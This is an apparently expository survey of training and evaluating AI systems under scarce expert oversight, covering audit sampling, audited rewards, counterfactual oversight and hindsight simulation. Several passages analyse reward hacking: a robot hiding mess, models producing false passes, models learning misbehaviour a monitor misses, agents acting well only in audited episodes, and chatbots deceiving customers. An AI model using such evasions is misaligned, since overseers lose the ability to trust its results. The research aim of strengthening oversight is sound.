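
The correction adds little because grouping has already used most of the information in the cheap scores. In the example with 10,000 rooms, the developer could sort the rooms by cheap score into ten groups of 1,000 and check ten from each. If the cheap scores are normally distributed, the standard error would be about 0.11, almost as low as the 0.10 from prediction-powered inference. Ten groups can be too many when checks are scarce. On one dataset with four types of task, splitting each type into ten score groups left most groups with only two of the 100 checks. Five groups per type worked better.

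Checking the uncertain cases more often reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it backfired when the judge was confidently wrong. For one system, the judge gave the highest-scoring group of answers nearly perfect scores, so that group got five checks instead of 25. People found that the cited evidence supported only 77% of those answers.

RobustASI was more accurate than a version of the same procedure that chose cases uniformly for 18 of the 19 systems, but it was usually less accurate than the simple stratified audit. Gao, Hu and colleagues measured their saving of about 21% against another active method, so that result doesn't show that adaptive auditing beats the simple design.

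Some designs improved the estimates but led to worse decisions. Setting quotas by the judge's uncertainty improved the estimates for most systems, but with 100 checks per system it picked the wrong system as the best 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional checks. Another design used a first batch of checks to help decide where to make the rest. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems relative to quotas based on the judge's scores alone. However, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so a developer who relied on them would be overconfident.

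### Faults that occur once in 10,000 episodes

An estimate of the average score can be precise even when the expert checks miss a rare disaster. Suppose the robot disables a smoke alarm while dusting in one of the 10,000 rooms, and only a thorough inspection would reveal it. If experts check 1% of the rooms at random, they have a 99% chance of missing the fault.

Suppose the disabled alarm is as bad as losing 1,000 points in one room. It lowers the true average by 0.1, about the same as the standard error in the earlier example. In 99 of 100 such audits, the experts miss the fault, so the estimate leaves out this loss. In the remaining one, the fault is among the 100 checks and lowers the estimate by 10 points. The estimate is still unbiased, because a 1-in-100 chance of a 10-point drop averages 0.1, but it is usually too favourable. A standard error calculated from an audit that missed the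 fault doesn't reflect the missing loss.

An audit that finds no faults provides little evidence about rare ones. To rule out a fault rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, experts would need to make about 30,000 checks without finding a fault. These would take 90,000 hours and cost about $7.7 million at Mercor's rate.

Choosing suspicious rooms helps if some easily measured sign distinguishes them. Suppose a smoke alarm's log shows odd readings, and a program uses the logs to rank the rooms, placing the faulty one among the 50 most suspicious 80% of the time. Checking all 50 raises the chance of finding the fault from 1% to about 80%, and leaves 50 random checks for estimating the average. But checking suspicious rooms doesn't help find a fault that leaves no trace in the logs. The chance of finding that fault falls to about 0.5%, because there are only half as many random checks.

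Even for common faults, the strength of the evidence depends on how the developer chose the rooms to check. If an expert checks only 100 of 10,000 rooms and all 100 pass, a formula from Choi and colleagues implies that the labels alone are consistent with any overall pass rate from 1% to 100%. Choosing the rooms at random makes the low rates very unlikely, but any particular unchecked room could still fail.

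### Different experts and new versions

The result also depends on which experts do the checking. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts evaluated language models' answers about business decisions, and the paper acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers.

Random disagreement among experts limits how much a cheap judge can help. In the earlier example, expert scores had a variance of 4. Suppose 1 of that came from which expert inspected the room. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average expert's opinion would then have a squared correlation of only 0.75, and 100 expert checks would be worth at most about 388. A detailed scoring guide might reduce the disagreement.

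A shared bias is worse, because more checks do not remove it. If one inspector does all 100 checks and is half a point stricter than most, the estimate will be about half a point too low, but the standard error will still be 0.10. Having several experts score some of the same rooms would at least show how much they differ. Arawjo recommends using a judge only for qualities on which people substantially agree.

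A correction can also become inaccurate when the system changes. Suppose the cheap scores for one version of the robot are 0.7 points too high on average. If the next version hides more dirt, its cheap scores might be 1.5 points too high on average, and a developer who still subtracted 0.7 would overrate it by 0.8 points.

Improvement in the system being judged can cause the same problem. Some judges mark yes-or-no answers by comparing them with their own. If a new system gets right everything such a judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra right answers as mistakes. Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge ranks a set of systems that improve on it in this way in reverse order. They argue that developers have to estimate a judge's bias again for each system because it can vary so much.

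The developer of the cleaning robot would therefore need new expert checks for every version. At 100 checks per version, evaluating a new version every week would cost about $1.3 million a year. The experts also have to remain available, and *EuroExec* notes that adding newer models to its results becomes impractical once the original evaluators can no longer give their time.

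## Training an agent that sees its true reward only occasionally

A batch of 100 expert checks measures one version of the cleaning robot, but reinforcement learning changes the robot after every batch of episodes. The developer has to spread the checks over the whole run if they are to guide training as well as grade the result. Amodei and colleagues called this setting *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, drawing on an informal essay by one of them, Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or of the steps within them, but its performance is still measured by its reward over all episodes.

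The baseline is to learn only from the scored episodes, which would be very slow. Amodei and colleagues suggested four ways to do better:

- *Supervised reward learning* trains a reward model on the scored rooms, then uses its predictions for the unscored ones, with less weight where the model is unsure.
- *Semi-supervised or active reward learning* tries to train that model with fewer checks, for example by asking for a score after a notable event such as a spill.
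- *Unsupervised value iteration* uses the unscored rooms to learn which situations lead to which others. A reward seen in one situation then improves the estimates for the situations that lead to it.
- *Unsupervised model learning* uses the unscored rooms to improve a model of how the office responds to the robot's actions, which the robot can use for planning.

In the random version of the problem, the agent sees its score on randomly chosen episodes. In the active version, which Amodei and colleagues found more interesting, the agent requests the scores it expects to be most useful, and should use few requests and little total training time.

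Much of the work is finding easy-to-check signals that predict the reward, and learning when to trust them. The robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the long inspection well, and later that visible dirt predicts it less accurately but is even easier to check.

Supervised reward learning had an early success in the Atari and simulated-movement experiments of 2017, where people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Finn, Yu and colleagues studied a different kind of scarcity in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the reward is available in some settings and never in others. A robot might train in a test office with dirt sensors under the rugs, then practise in customers' offices that have none. Their method treats the agent's own successful behaviour in the first setting as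 a demonstration and infers the goal from it. On control tasks performed from images, this worked better than training a reward model directly. But a test office is not a random sample of offices, and nobody scores the agent's work in the customers' offices, so a wrong inference about them could go uncorrected.

### A reward that corrects itself on average

Random audits make a correction possible. Let *R* be an episode's true reward, *R̂* the predicted reward and *a* the audit rate. Let *Z* be 1 if the experts check the episode and 0 otherwise. The *audited reward* is

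*R̂* + (*Z*/*a*) × (*R* − *R̂*).

Every episode gets its predicted reward, and a checked episode also gets the prediction error divided by the audit rate. Since *Z* is 1 for checked episodes, which occur with probability *a*, and 0 otherwise, the average of *Z*/*a* is 1, so the average audited reward is *R̂* + (*R* − *R̂*) = *R*. As in prediction-powered inference, this holds however poor the predictions are, as long as the audits are random.

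Suppose the model predicts 7 for a room that an expert would give 6, and the audit rate is 1%. The robot gets 7 if nobody checks the room and 7 + 100 × (6 − 7) = −93 if somebody does. The average is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−93) = 6, which matches the expert's score, though neither individual score is as close to it as a developer might hope.

The price of the correction is noise. If predictions are right on average, or even if they aren't, the variance of the audited reward is

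Var(*R*) + [(1 − *a*)/*a*] × (average squared prediction error).

The table applies this to rooms whose true rewards have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Variance of the audited reward at a 1% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a typical error of 1 | 1 | 4 + 99 × 1 = 103 |
| Always 6 | 4 | 4 + 99 × 4 = 400 |
| None (always 0) | 40 | 4 + 99 × 40 = 3,964 |

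Checking every room would give a variance of 4. Using no prediction means ignoring the unscored rooms and multiplying the scores of the others by 100, which gives by far the highest variance. Predicting the average score for every room provides most of the improvement. Using the model's predictions instead cuts the remaining variance by about three-quarters.

At a variance of 103, the robot needs about 26 times as many rooms to learn its average reward as precisely as it would if every room were checked. Because only 1% of those rooms are checked, it needs about a quarter as many checks. This is worthwhile only if practice takes little time or effort compared with inspection.

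A reward that is correct on average also doesn't guarantee correct training. Developers often train language models with an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that if training uses only this comparison, the audited reward gives the same policy gradient on average as checking every answer. But GRPO usually also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and then the two gradients may differ on average.

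In one of their examples, four of eight answers are *false passes*, which pass a quick test without solving the problem, and the other four fail. An audit catches one false pass and gives it a large negative score. This score inflates the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the caught answer's penalty to −2.42, while the three uncaught false passes still get +0.59 each. Applying the correction after the division avoids this problem. Common limits on the size of each training update can also weaken a rare but large correction.

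### When hiding the mess pays

Amodei and colleagues thought that a reliable but sparse true reward would discourage the robot from hiding a mess under the rug. Once the mess is hidden, the user's reaction no longer predicts the true reward, so an agent that pursues the true reward has no reason to hide it. They even hoped such an agent would become more open about its work, to get as much easily obtained feedback as possible about how its decisions would eventually score.

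Whether training produces such an agent depends on how the audits affect its reward. Suppose a properly cleaned room scores 7 on both the quick and the thorough check. Sweeping everything under the rug scores 10 on the quick check, because the room looks spotless, and 2 on the thorough one. Experts do the thorough check on 1% of rooms.

| Score for a room that experts check | Average for cleaning properly | Average for hiding the mess |
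|---|---|---|
| The quick score, with the audit ignored | 7 | 10 |
| The expert's score | 7 | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92 |
| The audited reward | 7 | 2 |
| −300 if the expert finds a hidden mess | 7 | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−300) = 6.9 |

Replacing the quick score with the expert's score hardly changes the incentive, whereas the audited reward removes it by giving each audit 100 times the weight.

The last row follows Saunders's proposal in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* to make the penalty for forbidden behaviour inversely proportional to the chance of detecting it. Saunders credits the principle to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain. In one application, an AI system has to write an original essay using a library so large that its supervisor can compare the essay with only a few of the books.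 If the penalty for copying is large enough, copying lowers the system's expected reward even when the supervisor has only a small chance of picking the right book.

Large penalties can have side effects if the system isn't sure what counts as forbidden. Saunders gives the example of a system that could analyse either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. It may choose the blog post, even though an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so much has been written about Shakespeare that it might repeat someone's work by accident. A fixed penalty also favours whichever doubtful actions are hardest to detect. Setting the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detecting each action would remove that preference, but the supervisor would have to know that chance.

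The audited reward works without such a list of forbidden acts, but it discourages hiding the mess only if inspectors find it often enough. If they lift the rug in half of their checks, hiding earns an average of 6, still less than proper cleaning. If they lift it in a third, hiding earns 7.3, more than proper cleaning. Auditing more rooms in the same way would not help.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this problem in language models. When they penalised misbehaviour that an automated monitor detected, the models learned misbehaviour that it missed. In their alternative, *gradient routing*, training changes only a set of added parameters when the monitor flags an attempt, and the developer removes those parameters afterwards. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. In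 their main experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model, misbehaviour fell nearly to zero after the removal, including the kinds the monitor could not detect, and the model still improved at its task.

The audits must also be unpredictable. An agent that can tell which episodes will get a thorough check can learn to behave well only in those. An early experiment with gradient routing modelled this in a small grid world, where reliable labels were scarce and the agent could recognise the labelled episodes. Gradient routing outperformed ordinary training. In a later reproduction, ordinary training did about as well if the researchers held back some of the reliable labels to decide when to stop training.

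Finally, experts must audit enough rooms. With batches of 512 rooms, a 1% audit rate means about five checks per batch. If the robot hides a mess in one room in 100, an expert will check such a room in only about one batch in 20, and the robot will be rewarded for hiding messes in the other 19. If hiding spreads to half the rooms, about two or three checks per batch will reveal it. Audits can stop hiding from becoming widespread, but they may not catch it while it is still rare.

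### Acting as the person would have directed

The same lottery can supervise decisions before the robot acts. Suppose the robot finds an earring in a wastepaper basket. It has a one in 1,000 chance of asking the owner of the office what to do. Otherwise it predicts what the owner would have said if asked, and does that. This approach is called *counterfactual oversight*.

The owner's real answers both train the predictor and test it. Because the robot can't foresee which cases will be drawn, the cases in which it asks the owner are a random sample of all its cases. If the predictor's answers match the owner's in that sample, they should match about as often in the rest. Examples collected in advance wouldn't give a developer this assurance, because the office might later contain objects that weren't in the examples.

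The owner can also think about each question for a long time, because the robot asks so few. A robot that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would ask about ten questions. If a mistake can be reversed, the robot could act on its prediction immediately and get the owner's answer later. A good prediction of the owner's *slow judgement* might be a better guide than the owner's hurried answer, and the developer could test this by comparing both with the owner's considered answer.

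The hard part of this method is predicting what the owner would say. The owner may never have said anything about earrings, and if a person answers only one question in 1,000, the robot would need to draw on general knowledge of how people treat lost property. It would also repeat any mistake the owner would have made. The person answering needs enough questions to stay in practice, though these could come from many robots.

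### Audits in language-model training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that studying the training records can't in general replace audits as a way to find false passes if the records contain only the quick check's verdicts. Suppose the quick check accepts two kinds of answer, and experts would reject one of them. Training would produce the same records whichever kind was wrong, so analysing the records couldn't reveal which kind it was. For the same reason, no method that relies only on these records can guarantee to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing the right ones.

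They then tested audits on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the quick check looked only at the last two digits. With no audits, training raised the acceptance rate on new problems to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When audits showed whether each of a random quarter of the accepted answers was correct, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

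Their method pushes the model away from wrong answers that audits have found, and adjusts the push so that acceptance keeps rising at the same rate. The task was artificial, and the method may not transfer easily. When Li and colleagues used the original version to train every parameter of a 3-billion-parameter model, it ruined the policy within one step, so they had to adapt it.

Li and colleagues ran experiments comparing ways to choose which answers to audit. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and about a quarter of its attempts at the start of training were false passes. The reward was 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for an ordinary failure and −2.5 for a false pass caught by an audit. The audits covered up to a third of the passing answers, and training lasted 40 steps.

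| What the audits covered | False passes in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Single answers chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups of answers, in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes | Almost none |

The failure of random audits is less surprising given the average rewards. A false pass still earned about 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.5 on average, more than the 0.5 for failing honestly.

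Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first worked because GRPO scores the answers in a group relative to one another. A false pass gets a boost of 3.75 if it is the only pass among 16 answers, but only 0.56 if 12 of the 16 pass, so auditing the group with one pass prevents more harm. This method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because its budget was a share of the passing answers, which became fewer as the false passes disappeared.

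The −2.5 penalty on caught answers removed false passes. Scoring those answers as ordinary failures, with no extra penalty, left false passes at 46% in a single run that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step.

Li and colleagues also tested the correction divided by the audit rate, on arithmetic puzzles with the 3-billion-parameter model. As the theory predicts, it worked with random audits, bringing false passes below 1%. But the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes. Checking every passing answer came within about two points of that method, so the goal of the correction was sound. The loss came from noise in the corrections and from which answers were audited.

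The audit rates in these experiments were much higher than 1%. On the programming task, auditing 10% of passing answers failed in both runs, and auditing 20% succeeded in both. A much heavier penalty at 10% worked for about 15 steps before false passes began to return. If 20% were also the minimum for the cleaning robot and nearly every room passed the quick check, 100,000 episodes would need about 20,000 expert checks, which would cost $5.2 million at Mercor's rate. There is no reason to expect the same threshold in an office, but the result suggests that an audit rate chosen by budget alone may be too low. Correcting more strongly for each audit did succeed at 10%, in one run.

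### Paying to see a reward

An agent that can choose when to see its reward has to decide how much that information is worth. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) studies agents that see a reward only if they accept a penalty for asking. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus these penalties.

Consider a robot that must choose between two floor polishes in each of 10,000 rooms. Its best strategy is to buy scores in the early rooms and then stop for good. If another score isn't worth buying now, it won't be worth buying in the next room either, because the robot will have learned nothing new and will have one fewer room in which to use the information.

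Deciding when to stop buying scores is hard because one more score will rarely change the robot's choice of polish, so a robot that considers only the next score will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many scores it might take to change that choice. The robot keeps buying scores while the cost of that many is less than the loss it expects from committing now, multiplied by an adjustable factor. For example, if 20 scores at 2 each would cost 40, and committing now would lose an expected 100, a robot with a factor of 1 buys another score. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in the price of a score.

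An agent learns more slowly when it must give up some reward to see each score. In the worst case, its loss compared with always choosing the best action grows with *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the number of rounds, rather than with *n*^(1/2) as it does when seeing scores carries no penalty. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 therefore multiplies the worst-case loss by about 22 instead of 10.

A reward is never worth observing if knowing it can't change what the agent does. If every route through the building crosses the lobby, for example, knowing the reward for crossing it can't change the robot's route. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with two mazes. In one, the path forks near the end, so the agent should observe only the rewards at the fork. In the other, the path forks at the start, so every later reward is worth observing because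 it helps show which branch is better.

Krueger and colleagues assumed that a score arrives immediately and that the agent can request one only for its current action. The first assumption fails when a judgement takes hours, and training may change the policy before the score arrives.

An agent can't always get a score on request, either. Research on *monitored Markov decision processes* separates the task from the monitor that reveals the reward. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) The monitor can have its own rules. For instance, the expert might visit only one floor, or a sensor's battery might run out. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent has to press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see any rewards. The best policy is to walk to the goal without pressing the button, since the reward counts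 whether or not the agent sees it. But the agent has to press the button at first to learn where the goal is.

According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), earlier frameworks could not describe rewards whose visibility depends on such processes. Some of these problems cannot be solved. If no expert ever visits the basement, and nothing seen elsewhere gives a clue about it, any way of cleaning it could be the best one. Early methods kept a separate reward estimate for each situation and action, which is possible only in small problems. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces these estimates with a model that can estimate rewards in situations the agent has not seen. The robot could then use experts' inspections upstairs to guess what they would think of the basement, but if it guessed wrong, no inspection there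 would correct it.

### Language models with few true rewards

Several recent methods train language models on a mixture of scored and unscored answers. A model trained without any true rewards, using the consistency of its own answers instead, often collapses later in training because it reinforces its mistakes. *TraPO* (2025) addresses this by adding a small set of problems with known answers. It treats an unlabelled problem as reliable if the model's progress on it resembles its progress on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the model averaged 42.6% on reasoning tests, against 38.3% for the best method that used 45,000 unlabelled problems. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it did better than a model trained on 45,000 labelled ones.

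*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links similar questions, lines of reasoning and answers in a graph, and uses the scored answers to predict rewards for their unscored neighbours. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters performed about 97% as well with true rewards for 20% of answers as with true rewards for all answers.

A language model can also supply the missing scores. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained a smaller model using a judge's scores for its reasoning and verified answers to some of the problems. The verified answers made training on the judge's scores more stable, while the scores helped the model do better on related tasks. Using both raised results on several mathematical reasoning tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points.

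*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) comes closer to auditing a policy as it changes. A model proposes improvements to language models, and a predictor estimates how much each would help, since testing them all would take a lot of resources. To limit over-optimisation, the method occasionally tests some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the results to the predictor's records. These tests can reveal errors where optimisation is most likely to exploit them, but random audits are still needed to estimate the average gain.

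These results are encouraging because they suggest that a language model needs few true rewards. But most of the true rewards came from answers that a program could check, and the researchers withheld rewards to imitate scarcity. Li and colleagues' thorough check was also cheap, and they assumed it was reliable. They did not test their methods with a check that was expensive or sometimes wrong, as an expert's three-hour inspection would be.

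## Collecting or simulating hindsight before giving feedback

An expert can inspect a cleaning for three hours and still not see that the solvent will ruin the varnish over the next month, so the expert has to guess how it will turn out. A developer can wait and ask for a *delayed judgement*, or have a model simulate what happens next and show the rater the result.

A rater's guess about how things will turn out matters most when the AI system can influence that guess. A shopper who rates a chatbot right after a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and much of what the shopper knows about the product may have come from the chatbot.

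### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three televisions. The method has five steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot, which can see the specifications of all three televisions. The customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of them or buys nothing.
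3. A *world model*, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. It might report whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needs.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares the service with another shop's.
5. Training shifts the chatbot's policy towards the kind of conversation the rater preferred.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the rater has to predict the outcome. Let *s* be the true state of the world, such as what each television can do, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state *s* and the customer acts on *z*. Then

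- foresight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*), using the probabilities the customer gives to each *s* after the conversation
- hindsight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*), using the probabilities the world model gives to each *s*.

The conversation affects both values by changing what the customer does. It also changes the customer's probabilities, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by making a product sound better than it is. The conversation can't change the world model's probabilities if the developer keeps it out of the world model's prompt.

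Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. Buying an unsuitable one has a utility of −1, buying nothing 0, and buying the cheapest suitable one 1.

| What the chatbot tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Switching from foresight to hindsight makes training favour the truth instead of the lie, even if the world model is imperfect. If it wrongly outputs 8K resolution 20% of the time, the lie has a hindsight value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, and the chatbot can't raise that 20% by anything it says.

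Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the prediction. But it can gain by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates. If the world model were wrong about one brand 60% of the time, lying about that brand would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would favour it. The rater also sees the conversation, so a charming chatbot might still get a lenient rating for a bad purchase.

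### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the rater. For a suitable purchase, they defined true utility as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They scored satisfaction from −1 to 1.

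The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained either by reinforcement learning or directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, reinforcement learning | True utility, reinforcement learning | Satisfaction, direct training | True utility, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

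With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and utility rose. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast when it recommended restaurants and online courses.

The benefit also extended a little beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before training. After training on shopping alone, it averaged 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with simulated hindsight.

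Whether hindsight exposes a bad answer can depend on what the simulated outcome includes. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer would have found that the racks adjusted and had no reason to complain, despite paying $180 too much. Telling the rater about all the products would expose the mistake, but real buyers seldom learn that much about products they didn't choose.

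### A study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the product.

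| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The other differences are far too large to be chance variation between participants. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and each chatbot gave everyone in a scenario the same replies, so the study sampled far fewer conversations than people. The second chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, which is reassuring.

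The purchases were also imaginary, and the median participant finished in under five minutes. The study shows that people change their ratings when they learn a relevant fact, but not how they would feel after a month with the television.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The value of a reply can also depend on what the user and the chatbot say next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating the next few turns, with another language model playing the user. The score is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

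task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction.

The middle term penalises conversations that give the user a lot to read and write, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but makes assumptions, such as that the user wants common words removed. Another first asks what the user needs. A judge that sees only the replies prefers the first because it looks more complete. A judge that looks two or three turns ahead prefers the second, because the user's answers lead to a working program.

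In simulated tests, this training produced an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The evidence from people is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of those using the trained assistant rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those using the original model. Later in the conversation, ratings of the trained assistant rose while ratings of the original model fell. One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

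Unlike hindsight simulation, this method simulates only the rest of the conversation. It can reward a chatbot for asking about the tone of a job application, but it stops before the employer replies. The simulated user also has to respond to what the chatbot says, so it can't be independent of the chatbot's words. A false claim could therefore please the simulated user for the rest of the conversation, unless the measure of task success detects it.

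Looking ahead can also teach a model to ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested a version trained on programming by asking it questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar side effect. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to question simulated users who held back information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for needless follow-up questions and for asking when it should have answered.

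### Simulated users who are too easy to please

A simulated user costs little to consult, but training against one can produce an assistant that real people like no better. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small assistant against different simulated users, including a language model told to play a user and the same model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. In a study, 283 people compared the assistants' replies side by side.

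| How the assistant was trained | Score with the role-playing user (out of 100) | Score with the fine-tuned user (out of 100) | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

A developer who tested the second assistant only with the role-playing user would have seen a gain of 20 points, but real people were about as likely to prefer the untrained assistant as the second one. Using a larger model for the role-playing user didn't significantly help, but training with the largest fine-tuned user produced a better assistant.

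CollabLLM used a role-playing user too, yet people preferred the result. One possible reason is that its reward included a comparison with a correct answer or a finished document, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and role play, and made no clear difference in mathematics and programming, where answers are usually right or wrong.

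Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give every detail at the start and to respond to mistakes without complaint.

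Their ratings were also generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had succeeded. In hindsight simulation, generous ratings could hide some of the disappointment that the simulated outcome is supposed to reveal.

Simulated users are hard to make more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave one model instructions based on their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people also scored poorly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following detailed role instructions. This is compatible with the success of Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user, which had to hold an open conversation rather than play an assigned customer.

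Newer methods try to get more feedback from each simulated user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to respond to each reply and evaluate it from the user's point of view. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant learns to predict how the user would answer a draft and to revise the draft before sending it. A real user answers only the draft they see, so a simulated user supplies answers to the discarded drafts.

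### When the simulator shares the policy's mistakes

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a policy's errors, and that reinforcement learning can then train the policy to win approval without completing the task. The risk is greater if the policy and the simulator learned from similar text. Suppose a cleaning robot's policy and its simulator have both wrongly learned that vinegar doesn't damage marble. The robot wipes a marble worktop with vinegar, the simulator predicts a clean worktop, and the rater approves. Keeping the robot's words out of the simulator's prompt wouldn't correct this error, and neither would simulating the outcome a hundred times.

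Liang and colleagues tested an extreme case that used Llama-2-7B as both the world model and the chatbot to be trained. True utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model. But predicting the effect of medical or career advice requires much more knowledge of the world than checking a television's specifications against a requirement, so errors shared by the chatbot and the world model could do more damage in those areas.

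Liang and colleagues also checked their simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model's choice of shop always matched the majority's. This is encouraging, but ten matches are still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the simulation's main conclusions hold.

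### Consequences after the simulation ends

Every simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ),

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, determines how much less each step counts than the one before.

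If each week counts 90% as much as the previous one, stopping the simulation after 50 weeks can miss at most 0.5% of the largest possible difference between two policies. If each week counts 99% as much, it can miss up to 60%. Simulating further ahead therefore helps, but the guarantee is weak for slow effects that still matter to the user. The guarantee assumes that the simulation is accurate until it stops.

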